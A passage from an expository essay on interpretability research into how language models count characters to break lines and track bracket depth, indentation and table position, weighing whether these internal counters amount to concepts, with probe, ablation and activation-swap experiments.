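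This squeeze affects how similar the states are to one another. The state for 42 characters closely resembles the states for 41 and 43, points away from the states for counts somewhat further off, and mildly resembles those further off still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", and they reproduced it without a language model by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere. Each point was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others, and the points settled into a curve with the same pattern.

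Researchers have found similar curves for the hues of colours, the dates of the year and the years of the twentieth century, all of which people have concepts of. They have also found one for token positions in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, though few people would call token positions concepts. The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence for either side of the dispute. One would expect such a curve whenever a network has to fit many ordered values into a few dimensions.

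Ten features can also describe the same curve, each responding to a range of character counts. At the word "called" in the example, two are active, one that responds between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Their relative strengths locate the count more precisely than either could alone. The ranges widen as the counts grow, which also happens when people and animals estimate numbers. Feature dictionaries of three sizes gave very similar ranges, so the division doesn't seem to be an accident of the method.

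Some features also show that the count isn't fully separable from the line width. Gurnee and colleagues show three that respond at roughly 20 to 45 characters. One does so in text of any width, another responds more strongly in text with long lines, and a third responds more strongly when the line is nearly full.

### Comparing the count with the margin

The model stores the line width in a different place from the count. Each line-break token holds the length of the line it ends, in features much like those for the count. To calculate how much room is left, attention heads have to compare the state at the current token with the state at an earlier line break.

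An attention head computes one vector from the current token, called a query, and one from each earlier token, called a key. It attends most to the tokens whose keys point in the same direction as the query. In the residual stream, the state for a count of 50 resembles the state for a width of 50 more than that for any other width, but their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, is only about 0.25. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, transform the count and width curves so that they match almost perfectly, with one rotated against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break just when the current line is nearly full. A head with an offset of eight would respond most strongly when the line has 42 characters and the margin is at 50.

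A coil also lets a head produce a peak near the margin. If the count and the width each lay along a straight line, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing as the line of text got longer.

One head can't measure the remaining space alone. The first boundary head's output, for example, is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses about three heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve on which each number of remaining characters has its own position. Two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in this estimate.

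The rotation works all along the curve, so the same heads can detect the margin at any of the widths tested. They also work with line separators other than a single line break, such as a double line break or a vertical bar. This is evidence against the model having learned separate habits, such as one for 50-character emails and another for 80-character code. The model computes its limit from the text, so it is more flexible than the digger wasp discussed earlier, which stops building her tower at three body lengths. But this kind of flexibility doesn't require a concept, since a thermostat also works at any temperature it is set to.

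The earlier lines of a text differ slightly in length, and how the model derives a single width from them remains unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may take the longest line or give more weight to recent ones, but they did not investigate this.

### Checking whether the next word fits

The last step takes into account the length of the word that the model is about to write. About nine tenths of the way through the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next token in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the sums of the two vectors for which the word fits from those for which it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested this rule on real text using only three dimensions. Given a random place where a line break belongs and a random place where it doesn't, the rule ranks the first as the more likely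 break 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicted the wrong next word.

In the aluminum example, the most influential feature responds when the next word would cross the margin. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs are a feature that responds to the approaching margin and one that draws on the model's knowledge of chemistry to promote the word "aluminum". Other features suppress the line break when the next word will only just fit.

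The line-breaking circuit uses only the length of "aluminum", so any other eight-letter word would work as well. This weakens one possible argument for calling the count a concept, which is that the count combines here with the product of the model's understanding of the text.

The circuit is also less general than a typesetter's rule, which could exclude every word too long for the remaining space. The model mostly checks whether its most likely next word fits, and doesn't systematically move probability from all the overlong words to the line break. Some late features do lower the probability of longer tokens in general, which helps when the model's guess at the next word is wrong.

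Line length can help predict the next word as well as the next line break. Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond, after a line has ended early, to the number of unused characters. If a line stopped eight characters short of the margin, the next word is probably at least that long, because a shorter one would have fitted. These features are distinct from the ones that track the running count, and the only evidence for their role is that they respond in the right places.

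### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the model. In one experiment, they took a single early layer, removed the directions that carry the count, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The damage was large when the next token was a line break and small otherwise. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

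Without the count, nearly everything the model does with prose, including its choice of subject, grammar and tone, goes on much as before. This is the paper's best evidence that the count is machinery rather than a concept. The evidence is limited, though, because ordinary prose rarely requires knowing a line's length except at the end of the line. Similarly, a woman who lost her concept of a triangle could still read most novels without difficulty. An experiment on prose could easily miss other uses of the count, such as answering a question about length.

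A second experiment replaced the count. At the end of the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average state for 42 characters from the model's activity and added the average state for some other count *c*:

*a*(new) = *a*(old) − *μ*(42) + *μ*(*c*)

The researchers changed the character count in three adjacent early layers at the last two words, "also called". They set the count at "also" six characters below the count at "called" to keep the two consistent. Changing the model's state in only six dimensions was enough to change whether it broke the line. Replacing the estimate of the characters remaining, further along the circuit, had a similar effect. The threshold there was ten characters, the length of "aluminum" with its space and full stop.

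These results support calling the count a concept in the loose sense, since shifting it moves the line break and removing it leaves most other predictions unchanged. But neither experiment tested whether the model can use the count in reasoning.

### The "@@" illusion

When Gurnee and colleagues studied the counting heads on a wider range of text, they noticed that some of them, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This string appears in files that record the differences between two versions of a program, where it separates a heading from the code that follows, so it makes sense to start counting after it.

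The researchers then put "@@" into the aluminum example, where it has no such function, without changing the length of the line. The heads still attended to it, and the model gave the line break a lower probability. To see whether any odd string would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same place. The model had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79. Most of the pairs lowered this moderately and left the line break as the most likely next token. A few lowered it much more, and most of those were pairs used in code or as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". In general, the more the counting heads attended to a pair, the more it reduced the probability of a line break.

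The researchers also asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Adding "@@" to one of them caused errors. The model's answers were consistent with counting only the text after the "@@", since it correctly chose the alternative as shorter when the text after the marker was longer than the alternative. The effect didn't depend on the order of the options.

This result is the paper's strongest evidence against the view that the count is available only to the line-breaking circuit. A model that spelled out both texts and counted the letters afresh should not have made this mistake. The simplest explanation is that the model uses the same counting heads to answer the question as it does to break lines, so an error in the count leads to an error in the judgement.

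The researchers changed the text here, not the internal state, so other explanations are possible. The model may have a separate method of comparing lengths that also treats "@@" as a starting point. Or it may have taken the question to be about the text after the marker, as a programmer might. Later experiments provide a more direct test by swapping the count that a model reports.

Even if the count does feed the judgement, it could do so as perception does, by supplying evidence for a judgement without itself being one. Gurnee and colleagues compare the effect to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. People who know about the illusion still see the lines as unequal but can judge that they are equal. One could look for the same separation in a language model by telling it that "@@" is part of the line and checking whether its answer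 becomes correct while its line breaks remain wrong.

### Other models, and labels that miss the count

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same states in models that anyone can download. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged.

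| Model | Correct line breaks | Best linear probe (R²) | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 (GPT-2) | 6 |

Size explains only part of the variation. Pythia-410m is much smaller than the largest GPT-2 but predicts more than three times as many of the line breaks correctly. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data. This seems likely, since counting characters does little to improve predictions when the training data contains little wrapped text. A good probe doesn't guarantee good line breaks either. The probe for Pythia-160m does slightly better than the one for Pythia-410m, but the smaller model gets far fewer breaks right.

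In most of these models, the average states for each count again lie on a smooth curve, and three dimensions account for 94% to 98% of the variance. In the three strongest models that T-Tech fitted, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters. This is close to the 150-character lines of the test documents, so the choice of text may have affected the shape that T-Tech found. T-Tech also made no interventions, so its results show where the count can be read but not whether the models use it.

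T-Tech then examined individual features, many of which respond to a limited stretch of the line. One in Llama-3.1-8B is most active around 62 characters, and one in Gemma-2-9B peaks near 69. Automatic tools had given these features labels that often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position. These tools typically have a language model read the passages in which a feature is most active and describe what they have in common. Passages that share only their distance from the last line break may have no words or topic in common, so a label could easily describe something incidental.

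Human experts had the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and could not tell them apart by looking through examples. Before that, they had trained probes for the wrong quantities, including a blend of token position and line width. They understood the features' roles only when they measured how active each feature was on text wrapped at known widths.

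This weakens the argument that the count is a concept because it has a description anyone can understand. It does have such a description, but people found it by guessing the answer and designing a test for it. The difficulty also means that anyone who surveys a model's concepts by reading automatic labels will probably miss many bookkeeping variables, and so overestimate how closely the model's internal states resemble the things people think about.

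### Testing the count in Llama

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the interventions that T-Tech's study lacked in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe for the count worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and the average states formed a helix. Removing the helix's three main directions greatly disrupted the line breaks, while removing three random directions made no difference. In text wrapped at 150 characters, removing the main directions increased the average distance between the model's first predicted break and the margin from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

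The effect depends on which directions are removed, however. Todd and colleagues also removed the three directions their own probes used to read the helix, and this had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The model evidently depends more on other directions than on the ones that are best for a researcher to read the count from.

They then tried to improve the model's line breaks by training its count alone. They adjusted a small set of added weights to move the internal states closer to a perfect helix, and gave the model no feedback on its predictions. Across widths of up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6. Because improving the count also improved the line breaks, this is strong evidence that the count contributes to the behaviour. The exact shape mattered less, since training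 the model to make its count more accurate along a single straight direction reduced the error almost as much, to 7.9.

When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. They had to copy 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at that layer to recover about two thirds of the improvement. Training the count had evidently changed other parts of the model's state that the line breaks also depend on. At least for Llama, then, a three-dimensional curve is an incomplete description of the count, and any argument about concepts that treats the curve as the whole representation is also incomplete.

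The results also limit the claim that the mechanism works at any width. Gurnee and colleagues tested widths of up to 150 characters. Llama's errors grow as lines get wider, and the ideal helix describes its states well only up to about 150 characters. Over the range from 20 to 300, the share of variance it explains falls from 69% to 18%, because the ideal helix would begin a second turn and Llama's states don't follow it.

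### Counting down in other tasks

A mechanism of this kind can also serve tasks unrelated to margins. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a set length, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer read the target length from the request, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears its end. When the researchers replaced the model's record of the target with one from a request for a shorter sentence, the closing word became much more likely at the point where the shorter sentence would end.

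The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Given two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will have the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the states at the ends of the first two strings with states from shorter strings, and the model then ended the third string at about the shorter length. The heads compare two aligned curves, one for the target and one for the current position, as the boundary heads do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model represents a length inferred from earlier strings in much the same way as one given in an instruction.

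The researchers also searched a large collection of documents and conversations for other places where these heads signal an approaching end. They found the last words of tweets quoted in news articles, the final characters of cryptographic codes, lists of coin tosses, the cells of text tables and the lines of haikus. They chose these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them. They also didn't test ordinary wrapped prose, so it remains unknown whether the heads that count down a sentence in Llama also break its lines, although the two models certainly share a design.

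An instruction can set the counter, which is awkward for the machinery view. Stich's subdoxastic states are cut off from the rest of what a thinker knows, but here the model represents a number in a user's request in the same format as a length it has inferred from the layout of the text. Still, these experiments show influence only from the instruction to the counter. A speaker who decides to talk more slowly changes the timing of hundreds of small muscle movements, but the decision doesn't give her thoughts about those movements. For the counter to be a concept in the strict sense, information would also have to pass from the counter back into the model's reasoning.

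### How the count becomes useful in training

The count begins to affect a model's behaviour only partway through training. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in artificial text with a single fixed width, and repeatedly tested the effect of removing the count. Early in training, removing the directions that would later carry the count had no effect. Then, quite suddenly, a curve for the character count formed, and at about the same time the line breaks became accurate. As the curve approached its final shape, removing it did more and more damage.

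Chaudhari also found signs of the transition in the network's weights. The updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and training briefly passed through a saddle, a region where progress is slow until the weights move in a direction that lowers the loss. Starting with smaller random weights delayed the transition.

The close timing supports the claim that the curve exists because it helps with line breaks. But Chaudhari's model developed the curve when it only had to learn where to break lines of one width. If such a network can form an ordered curve for the character count and come to depend on it, then finding a similar curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not evidence of a concept in the strict sense. That evidence would have to come from what the rest of the larger model can do with the count.

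## Tracking nesting depth, indentation and table position

Concepts usually carry over from one subject to another. A child who has learned to count stairs, for example, can count spoons without learning a second "three". A language model's bookkeeping variables would therefore look more like concepts if the model used one general notion of "how many" or "how deep" for characters, brackets, indentation and table rows than if it had a separate mechanism for each.

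Using the same state for brackets and table rows would not by itself show that a model has a concept, since a kitchen timer counts down for eggs and bread alike without having a concept of a minute. But sharing is relevant to the generality constraint, because if a model's state for "three brackets deep" has nothing in common with its state for "third row", there is no sign that it represents "three" as a part it can combine with others.

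### Earlier work, 2015 to 2023

Researchers first saw such counters in recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One memory cell tracked position within a line, starting at a high value that fell with each character until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or the brackets after an "if", and some grew more active as the code's indentation increased. The training signal reached back only 100 characters, yet one cell kept track of a quotation for about 230. Karpathy and colleagues identified these cells by watching their activity, which doesn't show how much the predictions depended on them.

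A network can use separate counters even for nearly identical jobs. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes a small recurrent network that learned to check sequences mixing six kinds of bracket. Six of its eight hidden units behaved as separate counters. The network may still have had a general way of counting, because it had to remember six totals at once and would need to store them separately even if it counted every kind of bracket the same way.

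*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports transformer neurons that respond to a token's position whatever the text, with the same pattern in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. The study covered Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on over staggered ranges of positions and together cover the whole text. The larger models have no such neurons, and their positional neurons give coarser information, such as whether a token comes before or after a certain point. Positional neurons are abstract in that their responses don't depend on the wording, but they track only one kind of position, and the more capable models seem to track it less exactly.

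Brackets are harder because they have to match. Programmers usually check them with a stack, a list that gains an item at each opening bracket and loses its latest item at each closing one. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether transformers learn something similar. They trained two-layer networks on sequences with two kinds of bracket, nested at most four deep. Every network chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights often had very different patterns.

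Wen and colleagues also proved why so many attention patterns can work. If the first layer supplies the type and depth of each bracket, the second layer can predict perfectly as long as the effects of each matched pair on later predictions cancel out. Even uniform attention over the whole text can meet this condition. The trained networks did much worse on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training, so they had not learned a fully general rule.

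The result shows that a network can match brackets without an attention pattern that a person would recognise as a stack. It does not show that the network lacks an internal record of depth, and the proof assumes such a record in the first layer. Two networks can therefore do the same job with different mechanisms, and a researcher who looks at only one component may miss the mechanism.

### Comparing four tasks in three models

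Among the position counters that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, those for sentences and paragraphs overlap somewhat, because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together. Features that are active this often also tend to come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, so the autoencoder may use two features for a single quantity. The number of features therefore doesn't reliably indicate the number of counters.

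In July 2026, Bassi and Tomar directly compared different kinds of bookkeeping in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. The four tasks covered bracket depth, Python indentation, position in a table, and the magnitude of numbers in ordinary text. For each task, they trained probes on the model's states at 4,000 tokens and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer for the variables with a fixed set of values.

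| Variable | Possible values | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 94.3% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Table row | 0–14 | 74.6% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 57.3% |

For magnitude, roughly the number of digits, the probes reached an R² between 0.54 and 0.69.

The bracket results are the least secure part of the comparison. The probes did far better than guessing, which would give about 9%, but worse than on the training data, where they scored at least 99%. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the probes had learned which bracket tokens happened to go with which depths, and that these associations failed on new examples. In addition, half of the examples were artificial sequences that always closed with a round bracket, whatever kind had opened.

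The variables' representations also differ in shape. Bassi and Tomar averaged the model's states for each value, as Gurnee and colleagues had done for the character count. For bracket depth and table column, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation needs two or three directions to reach that level, and table rows need between one and four, depending on the model. Magnitude needs four or five, and its averages follow no clear order.

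Bassi and Tomar explain the simple shape for brackets by saying that the token itself reveals the depth. This is doubtful, because an opening bracket at depth one can be the same token as an opening bracket at depth five. In their measurements of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths two to ten are nearly identical and the average for depth zero differs from them, so the single direction may mostly indicate whether the text is inside brackets at all. Some individual features do respond more strongly as depth increases, so the model has some finer information, but this is weak evidence for a general scale of depth.

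Four features in Gemma-2-2B ranked among the top twenty for more than one task. All four respond mainly to the value zero, as on an unindented line or in the first row of a table, and Bassi and Tomar call them "beginning of structure" features. So even the natural candidates for a general notion of "how many" or "how deep" mark a boundary across subject matters rather than an amount.

The tasks also shared few attention heads. Bassi and Tomar ranked the heads by how much each rearranges the distances between the averages, because heads that compare a count with a margin do this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Any two tasks shared between zero and eight of their top twenty heads, and no head was in the top twenty for all four tasks in any model.

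This is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so two random selections of twenty would share about two heads, and four would almost never have one in common. An overlap of eight is well above chance and may reflect some sharing. The heads also barely rearrange the bracket averages. On a scale where zero means no change, the highest score was 0.13 in Qwen3-4B and 0.03 in Gemma-2-2B. The bracket list therefore ranks heads by tiny differences and could easily omit a head that uses several of these variables.

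The amount of rearrangement for the same task can also vary between models. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B but 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models, although the probes decoded indentation about equally well in all three.

### Does the model use these states?

Bassi and Tomar also ran an intervention, but they measured its effect on their probes and not on the model's output. They took a token's values along the three main directions for a variable and replaced them with those of a token that had a different label. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, the probe's accuracy fell by 66 percentage points. Replacing the values along three random directions made almost no difference. They write in their conference abstract that this "causally confirms" where the information lies, but they state in the paper that it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on these directions.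 A model might encode its indentation level in these directions and still indent its code by copying the line above.

The information may also have survived elsewhere in the model's state. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction that a probe used and then trained a fresh probe on what remained. In a small transformer trained to report bracket depth, the fresh probe was also 100% accurate, because the first had used only one of several places where the depth was readable. Bassi and Tomar don't report training a fresh probe after their replacement, so the fall in accuracy shows that the original probe relied on those three directions, but not that the variable was readable only there.

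To test whether the network needed the depth information, Jiang repeatedly trained probes for depth and removed the directions they used. Removing 32 of the 128 directions this way eliminated 83% of the transformer's accuracy above chance, while removing 32 random directions eliminated 4%. The network therefore depended on its record of depth, which is unsurprising because its only task was to output the depth at each token. A model that writes code uses its internal state for many other things and may have other ways to decide when to close a bracket.

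After Jiang removed 100 directions, a newly trained probe still predicted the depth correctly 31% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. In Bassi and Tomar's averages, by contrast, a single direction dominates. A variable can look like a simple line when averaged over many tokens and still leave traces across most of the model's state.

### What a bracket tracker measures

The circuit that Gao and colleagues took apart gives a clearer view of what a bracket tracker responds to. They label one of its states "nesting depth", but true depth and the circuit's quantity follow different formulas:

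depth = opening brackets − closing brackets

circuit's quantity ≈ opening brackets ÷ tokens so far

The circuit's quantity usually tracks nesting depth well enough on short lists. It is 0.2 for a nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens, and 0.1 for a flat list of the same length. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the quantity falls to 0.05, lower than for the short flat list, even though the nesting depth hasn't changed.

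Gao and colleagues used this to make the model close lists incorrectly. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with one bracket instead of two. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. Lengthening the list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the weakness didn't come from the unusual training that made the circuit easy to trace.

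The circuit therefore tracks something closer to the density of opening brackets than to depth. Anyone who grasps depth knows that adding items to a list doesn't make the list shallower. A programmer can also lose count in a long stretch of code, but can go back and match the brackets one by one, which this circuit doesn't do. Its state would be a poor candidate for a concept of depth even if many other circuits read it.

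Some parts of larger models are more reliable. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of up to 7 billion parameters unfinished lines of Python that needed one to four closing brackets. The models write each ending as a single token, so "))" and ")))" are different outputs. Rai and colleagues checked which attention heads and neurons favoured the right ending at least 70% of the time.

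Most of the successful components worked for only one of the four endings. Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 attention heads, 27 worked for only one ending, six for two, and one for all four. That last head was almost always right and did better alone than the full model, which averaged 96%. Rai and colleagues raised some models' accuracy on the task from 0% to nearly 100% by amplifying the most reliable components. Those models already had the general mechanism, but less reliable ones had outweighed it.

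These components directly promote a particular output, so they need not reflect how the model represents depth earlier. A person uses the same idea of three whether she says "three" or holds up three fingers, although the movements differ. The test lines also followed a narrow template that varied little except in a number and the amount of nesting, so the exceptional head may have recognised four familiar patterns. Rai and colleagues' results don't show that it would also work for table rows or indentation.

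### Signs of a shared counter

The best evidence for a shared device concerns length rather than depth. The countdown heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct work on sentences, random strings and DNA sequences. The model's representation of a target length in one task most resembled its representation of a proportional length in another, with an R² between 0.93 and 0.97.

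This is transfer from one subject matter to another, which Bassi and Tomar did not find. But the match holds only after converting between units, so the shared quantity may be an amount of text, such as a number of tokens, rather than a number that applies equally to ten words and ten characters. Dunefsky and colleagues also swapped lengths only within a task. A stronger test of whether the tasks share one representation would be to move the length of a DNA sequence into a request for a sentence and check whether the sentence ends at the corresponding point.

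Even when a model is asked to count, its accuracy depends on the content of the text. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count strings of identical items and measured the length up to which each usually gave the exact number. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. The choice of separator would not affect a counter that worked on items in the abstract.

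Dai and Fan also found signs of generality. Across 16 models and 11 formats for the items, the choice of model explained 77% of the variation in this limit, while the format explained only 6%. A model that counts well in one format therefore tends to count well in others. In six open models, they traced the answer to a part of the state in the late layers that the models also use to copy or look up a number. So the mechanism for writing out a number is general, even if the count it receives depends on what the model is counting.

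A variable could still be a concept even if a model represents it differently in different kinds of text. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, looked for a common direction for order in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using digits, months and words for size. Each set had its own direction, and the three were nearly perpendicular at every layer. The finding is tentative, because probes fitted to about ten items in a space of over a thousand dimensions can easily settle on unrelated directions. But if it is right, it counts against using shared directions as a test of concepts. People have concepts of months and sizes, and we would still call them concepts if the brain represented "March comes before April" and "small is less than large" in different ways.

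Singh also showed that an ordered line of states can support inference. He trained small transformers only on neighbouring pairs, such as A before B and B before C, and tested them on pairs further apart. As the networks learned to judge these new pairs, their states for the items lined up in the hidden order. Like people and animals, the networks were also more confident about items far apart than about close ones. An ordered set of states can help a network reach conclusions it wasn't trained on if the rest of the network uses the states for comparison.

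## Experiments on when a model can report and reason with a line's length

Gurnee and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that the model can count characters and use the count to break lines, but left open what else it can do with the count. The most direct evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the J-space. The researchers gave a model short wrapped passages and asked it either to continue them or to answer a question about the line length. They then swapped the model's internal representation of the number for that of another number and checked what changed. Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

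### The Jacobian lens

The researchers wanted to find the states that a model is ready to put into words, including words it may say much later or never. They started from derivatives. Let *h*(*l*, *t*) be the residual stream at layer *l* and token *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian of the second with respect to the first is a table showing how much each number in the later list changes when one nudges each number in the earlier list. The researchers computed it on a thousand 128-token passages of ordinary text and averaged the results:

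*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), over all passages, all *t*, and all *t*′ from *t* onwards

This gives one table for each layer. To read a state *h*, one multiplies it by the table and then applies the model's own last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*l*) · *h*))

Here norm rescales the list, *W* holds a vector for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that the state, on average, makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

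Averaging over many texts separates a state's general tendency to make the model say a word from how the model uses that state in a particular text. In a question about legs, for example, a state for "spider" raises the probability of "8". It doesn't do this in most other texts, so the average mainly reflects its tendency to raise the probability of the word "spider".

The same averaging probably hides the character count. Ordinary passages rarely mention the length of their lines, so the count's average effect on words such as "forty" should be close to zero, even in a model that could report the count if asked. The lens therefore probably won't detect the counter directly, but it can show whether the model has turned the count into a number word.

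On a depth scale from 0 for the first layer to 100 for the last, the lens's readings are mostly noise until about 38. From there to about 92, they often name things that appear in neither the input nor the output, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. In the last few layers, they mostly give the next token.

Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer, which the researchers call its J-lens vector. These vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so unrestricted combinations of them could reproduce almost any state. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a state is the closest such sum, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

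To test whether the model uses a word in its J-space, the researchers exchange it for another. Suppose that they ask the model to think of a sport and the lens shows "Soccer". They write the state as some amount of the soccer vector, some amount of the rugby vector and a remainder, and then exchange the two amounts:

*h* = *a* · *v*(Soccer) + *b* · *v*(Rugby) + remainder

*h*(new) = *b* · *v*(Soccer) + *a* · *v*(Rugby) + remainder

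When the model then names its sport, it says "Rugby".

### Swapping forties for sixties

The line-length experiment used eleven short passages and asked the model to continue the passage, state its line length, or give the first letter of that number. The researchers recorded every token at which a two-digit number or a number word ranked among the lens's top three. Then they swapped the numbers in the forties for the corresponding numbers in the sixties throughout the text. The table shows the results for one passage.

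| Task | Tokens with a number in the J-space | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right column | Line breaks at the same column |
| State the length | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the number's first letter | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

On the other passages, too, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the swap reliably changed its answers to the two questions but not its line breaks.

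The first-letter question is the more important of the two. The researchers built the lens to find states that lead to words, so it is not very surprising that changing the state for "46" changes a spoken "46". In the first-letter task, the model never says the number. It has to work out the length, find the number's name and give its first letter, and changing the number partway through changes the answer. The model is using the length as a step in an inference unrelated to where lines end.

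The test is coarse because "F" is the right letter for any length from 40 to 59, so a model that represents the length only roughly would also pass. The swap was also inexact, since a perfect exchange would have turned 46 into 66 instead of 65. Several neighbouring numbers may have been active at once, in which case the swap would have moved a blurred estimate rather than a single value.

The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence that wrapping doesn't depend on the reportable number. If neither "46" nor "66" is active, *a* and *b* are both close to zero, and swapping them does almost nothing. The informative finding in the continuation task is the absence of number words. A better test of independence would have the model state the length and then continue wrapping the text in the same reply, so that number words were active while it chose its line breaks.

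The swap is more informative when the model answers a question. It changes only the directions for the number words, so it should leave the model's character count unchanged. If the answer came directly from that count, it would still have been 46. The answer 65 suggests that the model uses a number word as an intermediate step between the counter and the report, and that it relies on the word when the two differ.

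### Counting in silence

The model can also produce a line's character count without being asked a question. In another test, the researchers told it to count the characters in each line silently as it read. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "lines", "sentence" and "length" in the lower layers, and then "forty", with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" close behind. Without the instruction, the correct number almost never appeared. The instruction didn't include the number, so the model must have got it from the text.

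Its control over this is unreliable. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording of the instruction, which varied from a plain request to count the characters to a vaguer one to figure out the column number. Larger models tended to do better.

The neighbouring numbers may be meaningful as a group, with "forty", 39, 41 and 43 together standing for "about forty". The researchers interpret animal words in a similar way. When the model reads a list of animals, its J-space soon fills with animal words, including some that aren't on the list yet, and the researchers think the whole group stands for the category. An approximate length would fit a number derived from the rough early count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the typical error was about 5 characters. But it would also fit a fresh estimate, and the neighbouring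 numbers may appear together only because their vectors are similar. This is therefore only weak evidence that the number comes from the line-breaking counter.

### Spanish and French

A parallel experiment shows that a word can be in the J-space without the model using it. The researchers took eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For each, they asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space at about the same rate in all four tasks.

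The researchers then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. The model identified the language as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and for the currency before the euro it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it.

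An ordinary concept can have a routine use that doesn't depend on its reportable form. Writing in Spanish, for example, bypasses the J-space, but nobody would conclude that the model lacks a concept of Spanish. Line-breaking bypasses the J-space too, so that alone is weak grounds for calling the character count machinery rather than a concept.

But line length enters the J-space only when a task calls for it, whereas the name of the language enters by default. In this respect, line length is more like grammar. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the J-space. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" or a related token appeared at three places in the same passage. They found a similar result for verb tense.

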